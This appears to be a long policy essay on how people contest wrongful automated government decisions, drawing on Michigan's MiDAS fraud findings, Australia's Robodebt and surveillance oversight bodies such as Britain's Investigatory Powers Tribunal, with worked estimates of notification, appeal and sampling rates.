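The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Michigan Public (2016) reported the appeals figure from the state's Auditor General, and it may cover a slightly different period.

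| Fraud findings | Cases | Share that stood |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved on appeal | 4,955 | 8% |
| Not appealed, made by the program alone | 40,195 | 15% |
| Not appealed, made with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 56% |

About 7 per cent of these cases went through an appeal. If the Auditor General's figure held for all of those appeals, they removed roughly 4,500 fraud findings. The agency's review removed 43,928, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. On that estimate, about nine in ten of the overturned findings concerned people who had not appealed, and the agency corrected them only because it reviewed the files.

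The better-known error rate of 93 per cent is higher and comes from the first partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported before the agency had examined the remaining cases. In most of the reversals in the final figures, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so they could still owe money after the fraud finding was reversed.

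The review also shows what the agency could have learned by contacting claimants. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had played some part. In 72 per cent, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter and wrongly treated the average as proof of work in particular weeks. In another 15 per cent, or about 1,000 cases, staff reached claimants who had never appealed and obtained new information from them.

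### What stopped the program, and who got paid

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings without staff. According to the federal trial court, this was because staff had warned the director that the program was finding fraud too often. Bauserman sued a month later, and in November the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice had broken federal rules. Appeals may have helped staff notice the problem, though no single appeal ended the practice. Fox 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

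The lawsuits had more effect on the people already accused. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money from them until staff had reviewed each case, confirmed the finding and sent a new notice, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state had agreed to the order, which protected everyone with such a finding, including people who had never opened the first notice.

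Far fewer people received compensation. Bauserman's case was a class action, which lets a few people sue on behalf of many, but Michigan law gave claimants only six months to act after losing money. The Michigan Supreme Court therefore limited the class to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, as the State of Michigan (2022) explained when it settled the case for $20 million. About 3,000 people were to share the money, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Nine years after the lawsuit began, 377 potential members of the class still had to return a signed form by 19 August 2024 or risk losing their payment, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

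In a separate federal case, the trial judge found that the questionnaires fell far short of what the US Constitution requires and refused to dismiss the claims against two supervisors. In 2023 an appeals court disagreed about the supervisors, in the judgment FindLaw published as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. It found that the four remaining claimants had been sent notices and had 30 days to protest before the state took anything, and that no earlier case clearly made such forms unlawful. The notices thus helped to protect the officials responsible for them, even though claimants may never have read them. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

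Lillian Scott says she never received notices dated 9 May 2014, according to vLex's *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*. The agency took her tax refunds and part of her wages, and refused her request for hardship relief on the ground that debts arising from fraud did not qualify. She was still disputing delivery in 2023, when the Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity* (2023), considered both her attempt to challenge the fraud finding and an earlier ruling that she had received the notices.

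Her case is another reason to start the time limit only once there is proof that the person has received the decision and the grounds for it. This would give the agency a reason to check whether people have read its letters, while a limit that runs from the date of posting discourages it from checking.

### Australia's debt letters

Robodebt, which ran from about 2015 to 2019, compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total, so the program divided that total evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The program would treat him as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when he was out of work, and calculate that the government had overpaid him.

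Terry Carney, a law professor, sat for almost 40 years on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals. He says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the department's own data showed only 7 per cent of recipients had earnings as steady as the scheme's method assumed. The government raised 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people.

Most people seem to have received the letters and replied in some way. Carney (2020) put the number who did not respond at about 70,000, or roughly 13 per cent of everyone affected. But those who replied had to disprove the debt, much as the German civil court expected of the man the BfV had watched. They needed payslips, sometimes from employers they had left years before, and if they had none, the average still applied. As a tribunal member, Carney held that recipients were not responsible for producing payslips to avoid a debt,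 according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

Very few people appealed to the tribunal. Officials told a Senate committee that 450 people had done so between July 2016 and March 2018. According to YourLifeChoices, the tribunal had decided 416 of those cases by then. It left 265 debts unchanged, varied 10 and set aside 141, so about 36 per cent of the decided appeals led to a change.

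Carney puts the share of debts that reached the tribunal over the life of the scheme at 0.05 per cent, or about 400. That is probably too low. According to a minister's remarks in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the public inquiry into the scheme found 424 cases in which the tribunal had ruled against averaging, and the tribunal had decided others in the government's favour. Still, even 1 per cent would have meant almost 8,000 appeals, which would have required people to appeal more than fifteen times as often after March 2018 as before. These figures leave out people who asked the department to reconsider, so they understate how many objected.

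At first, successful appeals changed nothing for anyone else. On 8 March 2017 Carney gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. First-level tribunal hearings were private, and the government did not appeal to the next level, which would have made the rulings public. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports the inquiry's finding that the department felt free to reject the reasoning and carry on. The government did not tell all the tribunal's members about the rulings, so another member could hear the same argument as if it were new.

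Some of this may have been ordinary disorganisation. The manager of the department's appeals branch admitted to the inquiry that she had not read the key ruling from 2017. She said that her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her point about the volume is fair, but someone in the branch could have picked out the rulings that called a whole scheme unlawful.

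In October 2022 a new government dropped almost 200,000 of the scheme's open reviews of possible debts. The New Daily (2023) reported that about 124,000 people knew they were under review and another 73,000 had never been told. The reviews of those 73,000 people ended without a debt, but they had been under suspicion with no chance to respond.

### A closed blacklist, a phone check and a removed post

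The Dutch tax authority kept a list of people its staff associated with possible fraud. Being on the list could count against a taxpayer who asked for a payment plan or help with debts, and those who were refused had no way of knowing why. The authority switched the system off in February 2020 and later wrote to people who had been on the list, without demanding money.

These letters are a nearly pure case of after-the-fact notification. No investigation depended on the list any longer, so most of the usual reasons for secrecy had gone. The system had already stopped, so the letters could only help people repair the damage. A letter that confirms only that a person was on the list leaves them to connect the listing with a refusal several years earlier and to find out which other offices received the entry.

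South Korea's parliament introduced notices after the Constitutional Court's 2022 ruling, and the system is still in use. In August 2024, prosecutors in Seoul notified journalists and opposition politicians that they had obtained their subscriber details from phone companies. They had done so about seven months earlier, while investigating reports that had allegedly defamed the president. When people protested, the prosecutors said they had only been checking whose numbers appeared in suspects' call records.

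A recipient could do little with one such message, because a phone company had already handed over their name and address and that could not be undone. But the recipients were well placed to compare and publicise their messages, and together they could see how many people in politics and the press a single investigation had reached. The notices started a public argument about the scale of the checks, which is closer to discovering a fault than to providing redress. They might have achieved less if the prosecutors had checked the same number of people who were less able to draw public attention, such as delivery drivers.

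Online platforms send notices on a far larger scale. The Digital Services Act requires them to give reasons for their decisions, a duty X broke in Danny Mekić's case. Large platforms must also let users complain online for free for at least six months after a decision, and they may not leave the outcome entirely to a program. A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse.

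These reports cover the middle of the chain, which most police forces and intelligence services never publish. But a reversal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many users complained. If a platform reverses a third of the decisions that users challenge, its moderators may be careless, or users may challenge only the worst decisions. A platform can also lower its rate by reversing fewer mistakes. An outside researcher would need to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions to tell which explanation is right.

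### Who contests

The evidence on who contests decisions is mostly indirect. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists cost, time and not knowing one's rights among the barriers to going to court over a government algorithm. It also describes a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 (44 per cent) had appealed against a platform's decision. In Michigan, people appealed against 7 per cent of fraud findings. The true rate for platforms is likely to be lower than 44 per cent, because people who answer a survey about content moderation are probably unusually annoyed. Appealing to a platform is also easier than contesting a fraud finding, since it takes minutes and doesn't require payslips. Many of the 230 still had trouble, often because the platform gave no instructions for appealing or never replied.

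Low income makes all these barriers worse, and people with low incomes often have the most to lose when a payment stops. An unemployed person who wants to contest a decision has to pay the bus fare and, if they have since found work, may lose a day's pay. One advocate complained to Fox 17 that Michigan claimants had taken time off work and travelled to fraud hearings, only for the case to be dismissed when they arrived.

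Disability and distress also keep people from replying. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond to the letters for these reasons. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but it marked their files inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed. As a result, it treated people who were too ill to answer much like those who had nothing to say.

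The effect of language is harder to judge from these cases. It must matter, since people can't respond to a letter they can't read. But the Michigan claimants who sued understood the wording of the forms and still did not know why the agency suspected them. Translating the questionnaire would have let more people read it, but would not have told them what to dispute.

Fear of the authority can deter people from contesting a decision even when they fully understand the notice. Michigan's questionnaire mentioned possible criminal prosecution. In Australia, the government passed some debts to private collectors, who had incentives to mention every way the government could enforce payment. A person in that position may pay a debt they do not owe just to stop the letters. Someone flagged by police software also worries that a complaint will draw the same officers' attention again. An immigrant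 without secure status has more reason than most not to complain, even with an excellent case.

*Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) reports the criticism that a right to contest puts the burden on the people whom a decision has harmed. This criticism is strongest where the authority could find the error itself. Michigan's agency, for example, could have seen without any complaint that it had averaged wages over a quarter. The criticism is weaker where only the affected person has the relevant evidence, such as a dated draft or a delivery log.

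### From 2,000 wrong flags to eight corrections

Suppose a program wrongly flags 2,000 people and the authority notifies 16 per cent of them, the share notified in German interception cases in 2022. If 5 per cent of those 320 people contest the match, and half of the 16 challenges succeed, eight people get a correction and the other 1,992 remain wrongly flagged.

These rates are assumptions, and the German one comes from a different kind of surveillance. But they are easy to vary.

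| Assumption | Told | Contest | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 320 | 16 | 8 |
| The authority tells everyone | 2,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Everyone it tells contests | 320 | 320 | 160 |
| Everyone who contests wins | 320 | 16 | 16 |
| Michigan's rates of appeal and success | 320 | 23 | 22 |
| Australia's rates at the tribunal | 320 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Doubling the share of people who are notified, who contest, or who win would double the number of corrections, but the three shares differ in how far they can rise. The share who win can at most double, and the share notified can rise about sixfold. The share who contest can rise twentyfold, because so few people do it. An authority that already sends letters would therefore probably correct more errors by making replies easier than by sending more of the same letters. It could enclose a form listing the facts it relied on, with boxes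 for "correct" and "wrong", and have an official review every form marked "wrong".

The rates also affect each other. A letter that explains the grounds for a decision should raise both the share of people who contest it and the share who win, because people will know whether they have a case. A threatening letter could reduce the share who contest but raise the share who win, since only people with overwhelming evidence would dare to reply. An agency could then point to its high rate of corrected complaints even though most of its errors remained uncorrected. A tribunal that receives ten times as many cases may also take ten times as long to decide them, as Michigan's backlog suggests, unless it gets more judges.

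### Why contested cases are a biased sample

The two welfare cases show that a program's error rate can be higher or lower than the appeals against it suggest.

In Michigan, the appeals made the program look somewhat worse than the review did. Of the fraud findings that people appealed, only 8 per cent were upheld, compared with 30 per cent of those that nobody had appealed. One would expect this if people who know they are innocent are more willing to appeal. Suppose an authority notifies 1,000 people, half of them wrongly flagged. If 10 per cent of the wrongly flagged complain and 2 per cent of the others do, it will receive 60 complaints, of which 50 are justified. Anyone who took those complaints as typical would put the error rate at 83 per cent, when it is 50 per cent.

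Individual letters can steer people away from the most important objection, as happened in Australia. The averaging method itself was flawed, but many people disputed only their own figures because the government had asked them to in its letters. The appeals made the scheme look much better than it was. By March 2018 the tribunal had left nearly two-thirds of the contested debts unchanged, yet the government eventually cancelled every debt that rested even partly on averaging.

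The bias can also hide who suffers most. Suppose a program makes 100 mistakes about people who speak the official language well and 300 about people who do not. If 10 per cent of the first group complain and 2 per cent of the second, the authority gets ten complaints from the first group and six from the second. Staff who set priorities by counting complaints would start with the group that had fewer mistakes.

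Some errors never appear in complaints. If the agency had sent Pryce only a date and a result, he would probably have assumed there was some reason to suspect him, and the misread plate would have stayed in the record. Complaints are best used as leads for someone with access to the records.

### What one successful challenge can do

A single case can have a large effect, but in Australia only a case in open court did. In May 2019, just before the hearing in the first Federal Court challenge, the government cancelled the debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. It also reduced the debt to zero in a second case, brought by a woman named Amato, but that case survived, only because the government would not pay interest on money it had already taken from her. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, according to the report *Royal Commission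 into the Robodebt Scheme*, and in 2020 it settled a class action and cut the existing debts to zero.

A dispute over interest on one person's debt helped hundreds of thousands of people, more than two and a half years after Carney had reached much the same conclusion in a first, private ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a 2021 Federal Court judgment in which the court concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

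Bauserman's case was harder to end with a refund. The agency cancelled its findings against him and returned his money, but he was suing, on behalf of others as well as himself, over how the money was taken. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for how the money was taken. A law on notification could provide the same protection. If an authority corrects a match after a complaint, the reviewing body should be able to keep the case open, publish its reasoning without naming the person, and require the authority to look for other people with the same error.

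The scope of the order also matters. In a January 2022 lawsuit over other unemployment debts, a Michigan judge's rulings led the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency to pause collection only for people who had appealed or protested in time. Claimants who had missed the deadline got no protection, however strong their case. The agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025) reported that the judge later ended the pause. The 2017 order over MiDAS, by contrast, had required the agency to check every accusation before it resumed collection, whether or not the person had replied.

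## Oversight that does not wait for the affected person

Michigan's unemployment agency corrected most of its false fraud findings by rereading its own files, including those of people who had never answered a letter. A country could look for wrong matches the same way, by having overseers check the files instead of relying on the people a program has flagged. Such overseers already exist, mostly for surveillance and data protection. Some can act only when a person who suspects something comes forward, while others can start a review on their own.

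### A tribunal for people with a suspicion

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about covert surveillance by the intelligence services, the police and other public bodies. In *Kennedy*, the Strasbourg court accepted it as a remedy that does not depend on people being notified of the surveillance. Singh (2025) explained how it works in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, a lecture he gave after seven years as its president.

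Complainants often only need to describe what happened as far as they know or believe. The tribunal then investigates. If it doubts an authority's answer, it can send in inspectors, without warning if necessary. When one police force said it held no relevant information, inspectors went to its offices, interviewed staff and examined its records. For secret hearings, the tribunal can appoint a lawyer to cross-examine witnesses and make the arguments that the absent complainant would have made.

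Complaints to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rose from fewer than 100 in 2001 to about 250 in 2015 and more than 400 in 2023. Roughly a third concern the police and other law enforcement agencies, a third the intelligence services, and a third councils and other public bodies. From 2017 to 2021 the tribunal decided 1,240 cases and found for the complainant in about a dozen, or 1 per cent, with none in 2020 or 2021. Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained* notes that an earlier tribunal for intercepted communications, created in 1985, never upheld a complaint. The Register's *I spy a secret High Court* (2016) reports that the present tribunal upheld no complaint about the intelligence agencies' surveillance until documents leaked by Edward Snowden supported one.

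These figures are a poor measure of how often surveillance is unlawful. The tribunal dismisses most complaints as "frivolous or vexatious", and secret powers attract complaints from people who are not being watched. Many people with good cases never complain, because effective surveillance goes unnoticed. A 1 per cent success rate could mean that agencies are careful, or that they are careless but their targets suspect nothing.

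Publicity can lead people to suspect surveillance even if they have not received a letter telling them about it. In Northern Ireland, a long-running case about police surveillance of two journalists, Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, drew wide attention. According to The Irish News' *Snoop figures treble in three years* (2024), complaints naming the Police Service of Northern Ireland rose from nine in 2022 to 16 in 2023, and had already reached 33 in 2024 when the newspaper counted them. The case may explain part of that rise.

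Another journalist, Vincent Kearney, won £20,000 in July 2026 because MI5 and the same police force had unlawfully obtained his communications data, according to Scottish Legal News' *Former BBC journalist awarded £20,000 over unlawful MI5 surveillance*. The Irish Times' *MI5 and PSNI to pay damages to ex-BBC editor Vincent Kearney* (2026) reports that the surveillance spanned ten years. Journalists who cover the police have more reason than most people to wonder whether the police are watching them.

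Even complainants who win may have to pay their own legal costs, because the tribunal cannot order an authority to pay them. McCaffrey and Birney asked for their costs after the police repeatedly handed over documents late or incomplete. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police could not be penalised with a costs order, according to The Detail's *Journalists subject to unlawful surveillance denied legal costs* (2026). The tribunal had found some merit in the argument that it needs this power. Without it, an authority can make a complaint more expensive by delaying disclosure, and doesn't have to cover the added expense.

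Complainants who lose often get the same ambiguous answer as Kennedy, listed as "no determination" in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes*. Even a company with excellent lawyers can end up arguing about secrecy for much of its case. Apple and several campaigners challenged the home secretary's power to give companies a technical capability notice, which requires them to stay able to help with surveillance. The government at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret, but the tribunal refused. At the hearing described in Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the parties argued over whether the government had to confirm that it had given Apple a notice, although the claimants said this was already obvious. The judges excluded the campaigners from one part of the hearing, and both the campaigners and Apple from another.

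### Checking police files on someone's behalf

When the police refuse to show someone their data, EU law lets that person ask the data protection authority to check it for them instead. The Belgian man who was refused a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations tried this in 2020. Four months later, the police data supervisor told his lawyer that it had compared his data with the police databases and that, "if necessary", the data had been amended or erased. He could not tell from this whether anything had needed correcting.

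In that case, C-333/22, the CJEU treated the supervisor's decision to close the check as legally binding on him, so a court must be able to review it. That court must be able to see the grounds and evidence behind the supervisor's conclusion, including the reasons the police recorded for refusing access. The CJEU upheld the EU rule that allows a bare answer, but did not accept such an answer in every case. National law must weigh secrecy against the person's interests and, as far as possible, leave the supervisor some freedom to say briefly what it found and corrected. The supervisor should confer confidentially with the police before deciding what to say.

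This procedure starts with a request, so it helps only people who think to ask. The supervisor can see the police databases and order corrections, so its check is more useful than a letter from the police refusing access. But it may not know which facts to doubt. If it checked the file of Owen Pryce, the invented van driver with two misread trips on his record, it might find four camera records stored lawfully and close the case. If it did notice the mistake and erased the trips without telling him, his file would be correct, but he would not learn that he had grounds to claim compensation for the search.

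Supervisors can also be slow. In Britain, people have gone to a tribunal to make the data protection regulator deal with their complaints, which takes more persistence than most people show. The Upper Tribunal had to decide how far the tribunal's power to do this goes in *James Killock and Michael Veale v The Information Commissioner* (2021).

### Inspectors who choose their own files

Inspectors can review decisions on their own initiative, without waiting for the affected person to be notified or to complain. They choose what to examine, and with access to systems and logs they can find faults that no affected person could see. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the use of surveillance powers in Britain, found that the Home Office had made a mistake in 2021 in how it signed warrants out of hours. IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory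 powers* records that the Home Office has since put measures in place to prevent this mistake. Even an accurate notice might not have told a person under surveillance about the problem with the signature.

Inspectors who can only recommend changes depend on the agency to make them. In the same document, MI5 agreed only to "consider how best to resolve the issue" on another problem, and IPCO promised an update in its report for the following year. For automated matches, inspectors would need the power to correct a file, suspend a criterion and order the authority to look for similar mistakes.

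Inspectors also need to choose some files at random. If they check only suspicious cases, they may find many errors but cannot estimate how common errors are. Suppose a program flags 10,000 people in a year and a fifth of the flags are wrong. An inspector who checks 400 of their files at random should find about 80 errors. The standard error, which measures chance variation, is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400), or 0.02, so about two such samples in three will give an error rate within two percentage points of the true 20 per cent, and about 19 in 20 will give one within four.

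The precision of the estimate depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the program. Even if the program flagged a million people, 400 files would give almost the same precision. The estimate would also avoid the bias in complaints, since it doesn't depend on who is angry, literate or rich enough to object. But the inspector, not the agency, must draw the sample.

The program in this example wrongly flags 2,000 people, the same number as in the earlier example where notification led to eight corrections. The sample finds 80 of these errors, ten times as many, but misses the other 1,920. Inspectors can find many of those if the errors have a common cause. If 50 of the 80 errors came from one type of camera that misreads a certain letter, there would probably be about 1,250 such errors in all the files, and the authority could recheck every match that relied on those cameras.

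Random samples often miss rare but serious harm. If ten of the 10,000 matches led to something like the deportation of the wrong person, a sample of 400 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Random samples also give imprecise estimates for small groups. A minority that makes up a tenth of the people flagged would contribute about 40 files, and the standard error for that group would be about six percentage points. An inspector who wants to compare the minority with everyone else should draw 200 files from each group, which reduces each standard error to less than three points.

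### Complaints by associations

Campaign groups can notice a general problem that no single person could prove. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit group that works on data protection to complain or sue for them. EU countries can also let such a group act without anyone's authorisation if it believes that an organisation has infringed people's rights in using their data.

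A group can help people who don't know that a program flagged them only if it can act without their authorisation, and each country can choose whether to allow that. The EU's police directive provides only for groups that the affected person has authorised. Unless national law goes further, a group that wants to complain on behalf of drivers flagged by police would therefore first have to find a driver who knows about the flag. In the Belgian case, the Ligue des droits humains sued alongside a man who already knew that the police had data on him.

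Groups can sometimes bring a case themselves. Liberty and Privacy International took MI5 to the tribunal over its failure, for a considerable period, to follow legal safeguards for the personal data it held (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2023). An individual would have struggled to bring that case, because the fault lay in how MI5 handled everybody's data. Inspectors were supervising MI5 in those years, but their access was not enough to prevent the failure.

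A group has no access to secret files until a court or regulator obtains them, so it has to start with a leak, a published document or evidence from another lawsuit. It may also reasonably prefer cases that suit its campaigns. If it wins, the ruling may change the rules without correcting anyone's record. A court could address that by ordering the authority to search for the people affected, as the federal court did in Michigan.

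### Approval before use

Overseers can also step in before any harm occurs. Surveillance law often requires a judge or an independent body to approve a measure before officials carry it out. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* counts just under 360,000 authorisations in one year, nearly 1,000 a day, and judges refused few of the requests they reviewed. Few refusals could mean that officials prepare their requests carefully because they expect scrutiny, or that approval has become routine. Outsiders would need to see a sample of the requests to know which.

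Nobody can approve a match in advance, because nobody knows whom the program will flag. An independent body could instead approve the program, or what officials do after a match. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose approving the program. Selling or using a high-risk AI system would be unlawful until its provider had shown that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A public authority would grant the licence, publish the provider's justification or a summary of it, and reconsider the risks periodically.

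One reason they give is that someone with a job and a family cannot find out which of thousands of companies hold data about them, let alone check whether each used it fairly. Another is that regulators who intervene late can face an unpleasant choice, as in Italy in 2023, when a ban on the companion chatbot Replika distressed people who had come to depend on it. Licence fees could also help pay for regulators. They accept that licensing everything at once might be unworkable, and suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices. For example, once a system affects more than a million people, its provider would have to show that it is fair, accurate and valid.

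The EU's AI Act already requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but for most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider does it itself. Under a licensing scheme, someone else would decide, and the provider would bear the burden of proof. That could have stopped Robodebt, because a competent examiner with the department's own earnings data could have rejected the averaging method before the first letter went out.

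Tests before use would not have helped Pryce. A program can pass them and still produce a wrong match when a camera gets dirty, an agency supplies an old address or officials start using a score for a purpose nobody tested. The public summary would also be hard to write if the program were secret. A licensing body with security clearance could examine such a program in full, but outsiders would have to trust its judgment.

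| Form of oversight | What starts it | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can order | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | A person's suspicion | Secret files, and what inspectors find | Compensation, destruction of data | People who suspect nothing |
| Check on a person's behalf | A request | Police data and the reasons for refusing access | Correction or erasure | The person may learn only that a check took place |
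| Own-initiative review | The inspector's decision | Systems, logs and sampled files | Sometimes only recommendations | Facts that are not in the files |
| Complaint by an association | Evidence of a general problem | Public material, until a court or regulator gets more | Whatever that court or regulator can order | Secret problems that never leak |
| Approval before use | An application | Design, test results and planned use | Refusal or conditions | Mistakes that arise in use |

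### Why overseers still need the person

Supporters of notification can reply that these arrangements make people rely on officials they cannot watch to protect their rights. Overseers may come to share the outlook of the agencies they supervise, since they meet the same officials year after year and rely on them for information. Germany's G10 Commission even has to decide whether to withhold notice of interceptions that it approved itself. In Britain, the Home Office funds the tribunal and provides its premises and staff. Singh says the tribunal is nonetheless independent, and since 2023 the lord chancellor, rather than the home secretary, has been responsible for appointing its members. As explained above, the low success rate of complaints to the tribunal does not prove capture, but a complainant who receives an answer without reasons cannot rule it out.

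Money and expertise are a more visible problem. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025) mentions constrained resources, the technical expertise that AI demands and continuing concerns about outdated systems for managing intercepted material. An inspectorate short of engineers may check whether officials filled in the right form after a match without asking why the program produced the match. Notification still requires some staff, because somebody must answer the people who write back, but recipients do part of the checking for free.

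Affected people also know things that no log contains. A bank transfer that looks like payment for smuggling may be a brother repaying a loan. If half of the 80 errors in the inspector's sample could be recognised only with such knowledge, the inspector would find the other 40 and report an error rate of 10 per cent. A larger sample would make that figure more precise but no more accurate. The inspector could find more of these errors by contacting people in the sample wherever this was safe and asking them to check the facts, much as Michigan's staff did with claimants who had never appealed.

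This reply is strongest for errors about a person's own life and weakest for errors in the method, such as averaging income. It also suggests that late notices have a use besides correcting the match. When people finally receive letters about cases that an overseer kept secret for years, some will go to court, where judges can see whether the secrecy was justified. An overseer who expects this is less likely to approve every request.

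### Putting the parts together

A combined system could begin with notice by default. When officials first act on a match, the software would set a date for a letter, perhaps six months later. An independent body would send the letter on that date unless the agency had already requested and received a deferral. Because a mistaken letter could endanger an informant, the body should warn the agency a few weeks beforehand and delay the letter if there is an obvious danger, but only for a short, fixed time.

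The body would also review every deferral without waiting for a complaint, and again when the deferral expired. Suppose the agency asks to defer 4,000 of its 10,000 letters each year. At 20 minutes a file, the first year's requests would take about 1,330 hours, less than one reviewer's working year. If each deferral lasted three years and was reviewed every year, the body would eventually do 12,000 reviews a year, which would take two or three people. A file containing informants' reports might take two hours, and if every file took that long, the body would need about 15 reviewers. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the work is affordable for a program of this size and could become expensive for one that flags a million people.

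Each review should check whether the program identified the right person, as well as whether the secrecy is justified. If the reviewer finds that the program confused two people, the agency can correct the file that day, even if it cannot tell either of them for years. Where the mistake led to a search or a lost job, the reviewer could refer the case to a tribunal, where an appointed lawyer would represent the person who does not yet know about it. Compensation could then wait until it is safe to notify that person.

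Published counts would let outsiders see whether the system works while giving smugglers very little help. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* already has a chapter on errors and an annex on serious ones. For automated matches, the yearly figures should include how many people the authority told, could not reach, put off telling and decided never to tell, with the number of corrections in each group.

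An agency might be tempted to defer letters in cases that embarrass it. Inspectors can look for this by adding random samples of files to the counts of sent and deferred letters. Suppose they check 400 files from each group and find errors in 20 per cent of the cases where letters were sent and 30 per cent of those where they were deferred. The standard error of the difference is about three points, so a ten-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as weaker information in cases that involve foreign partners, but the agency would have to give that explanation to someone who can read the files.

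A licensing body could refuse permission for any program that doesn't record its matches and set a date for each letter, and could make renewal depend on the error rate in the inspectors' sample. If the licence allowed an error rate of 15 per cent and the inspectors found 20 per cent in a sample of 400, the true rate would probably lie between 16 and 24 per cent, and the body would have good grounds to suspend the program. With a sample of 50, the range would be roughly 9 to 31 per cent, which is too wide to justify a suspension by itself.
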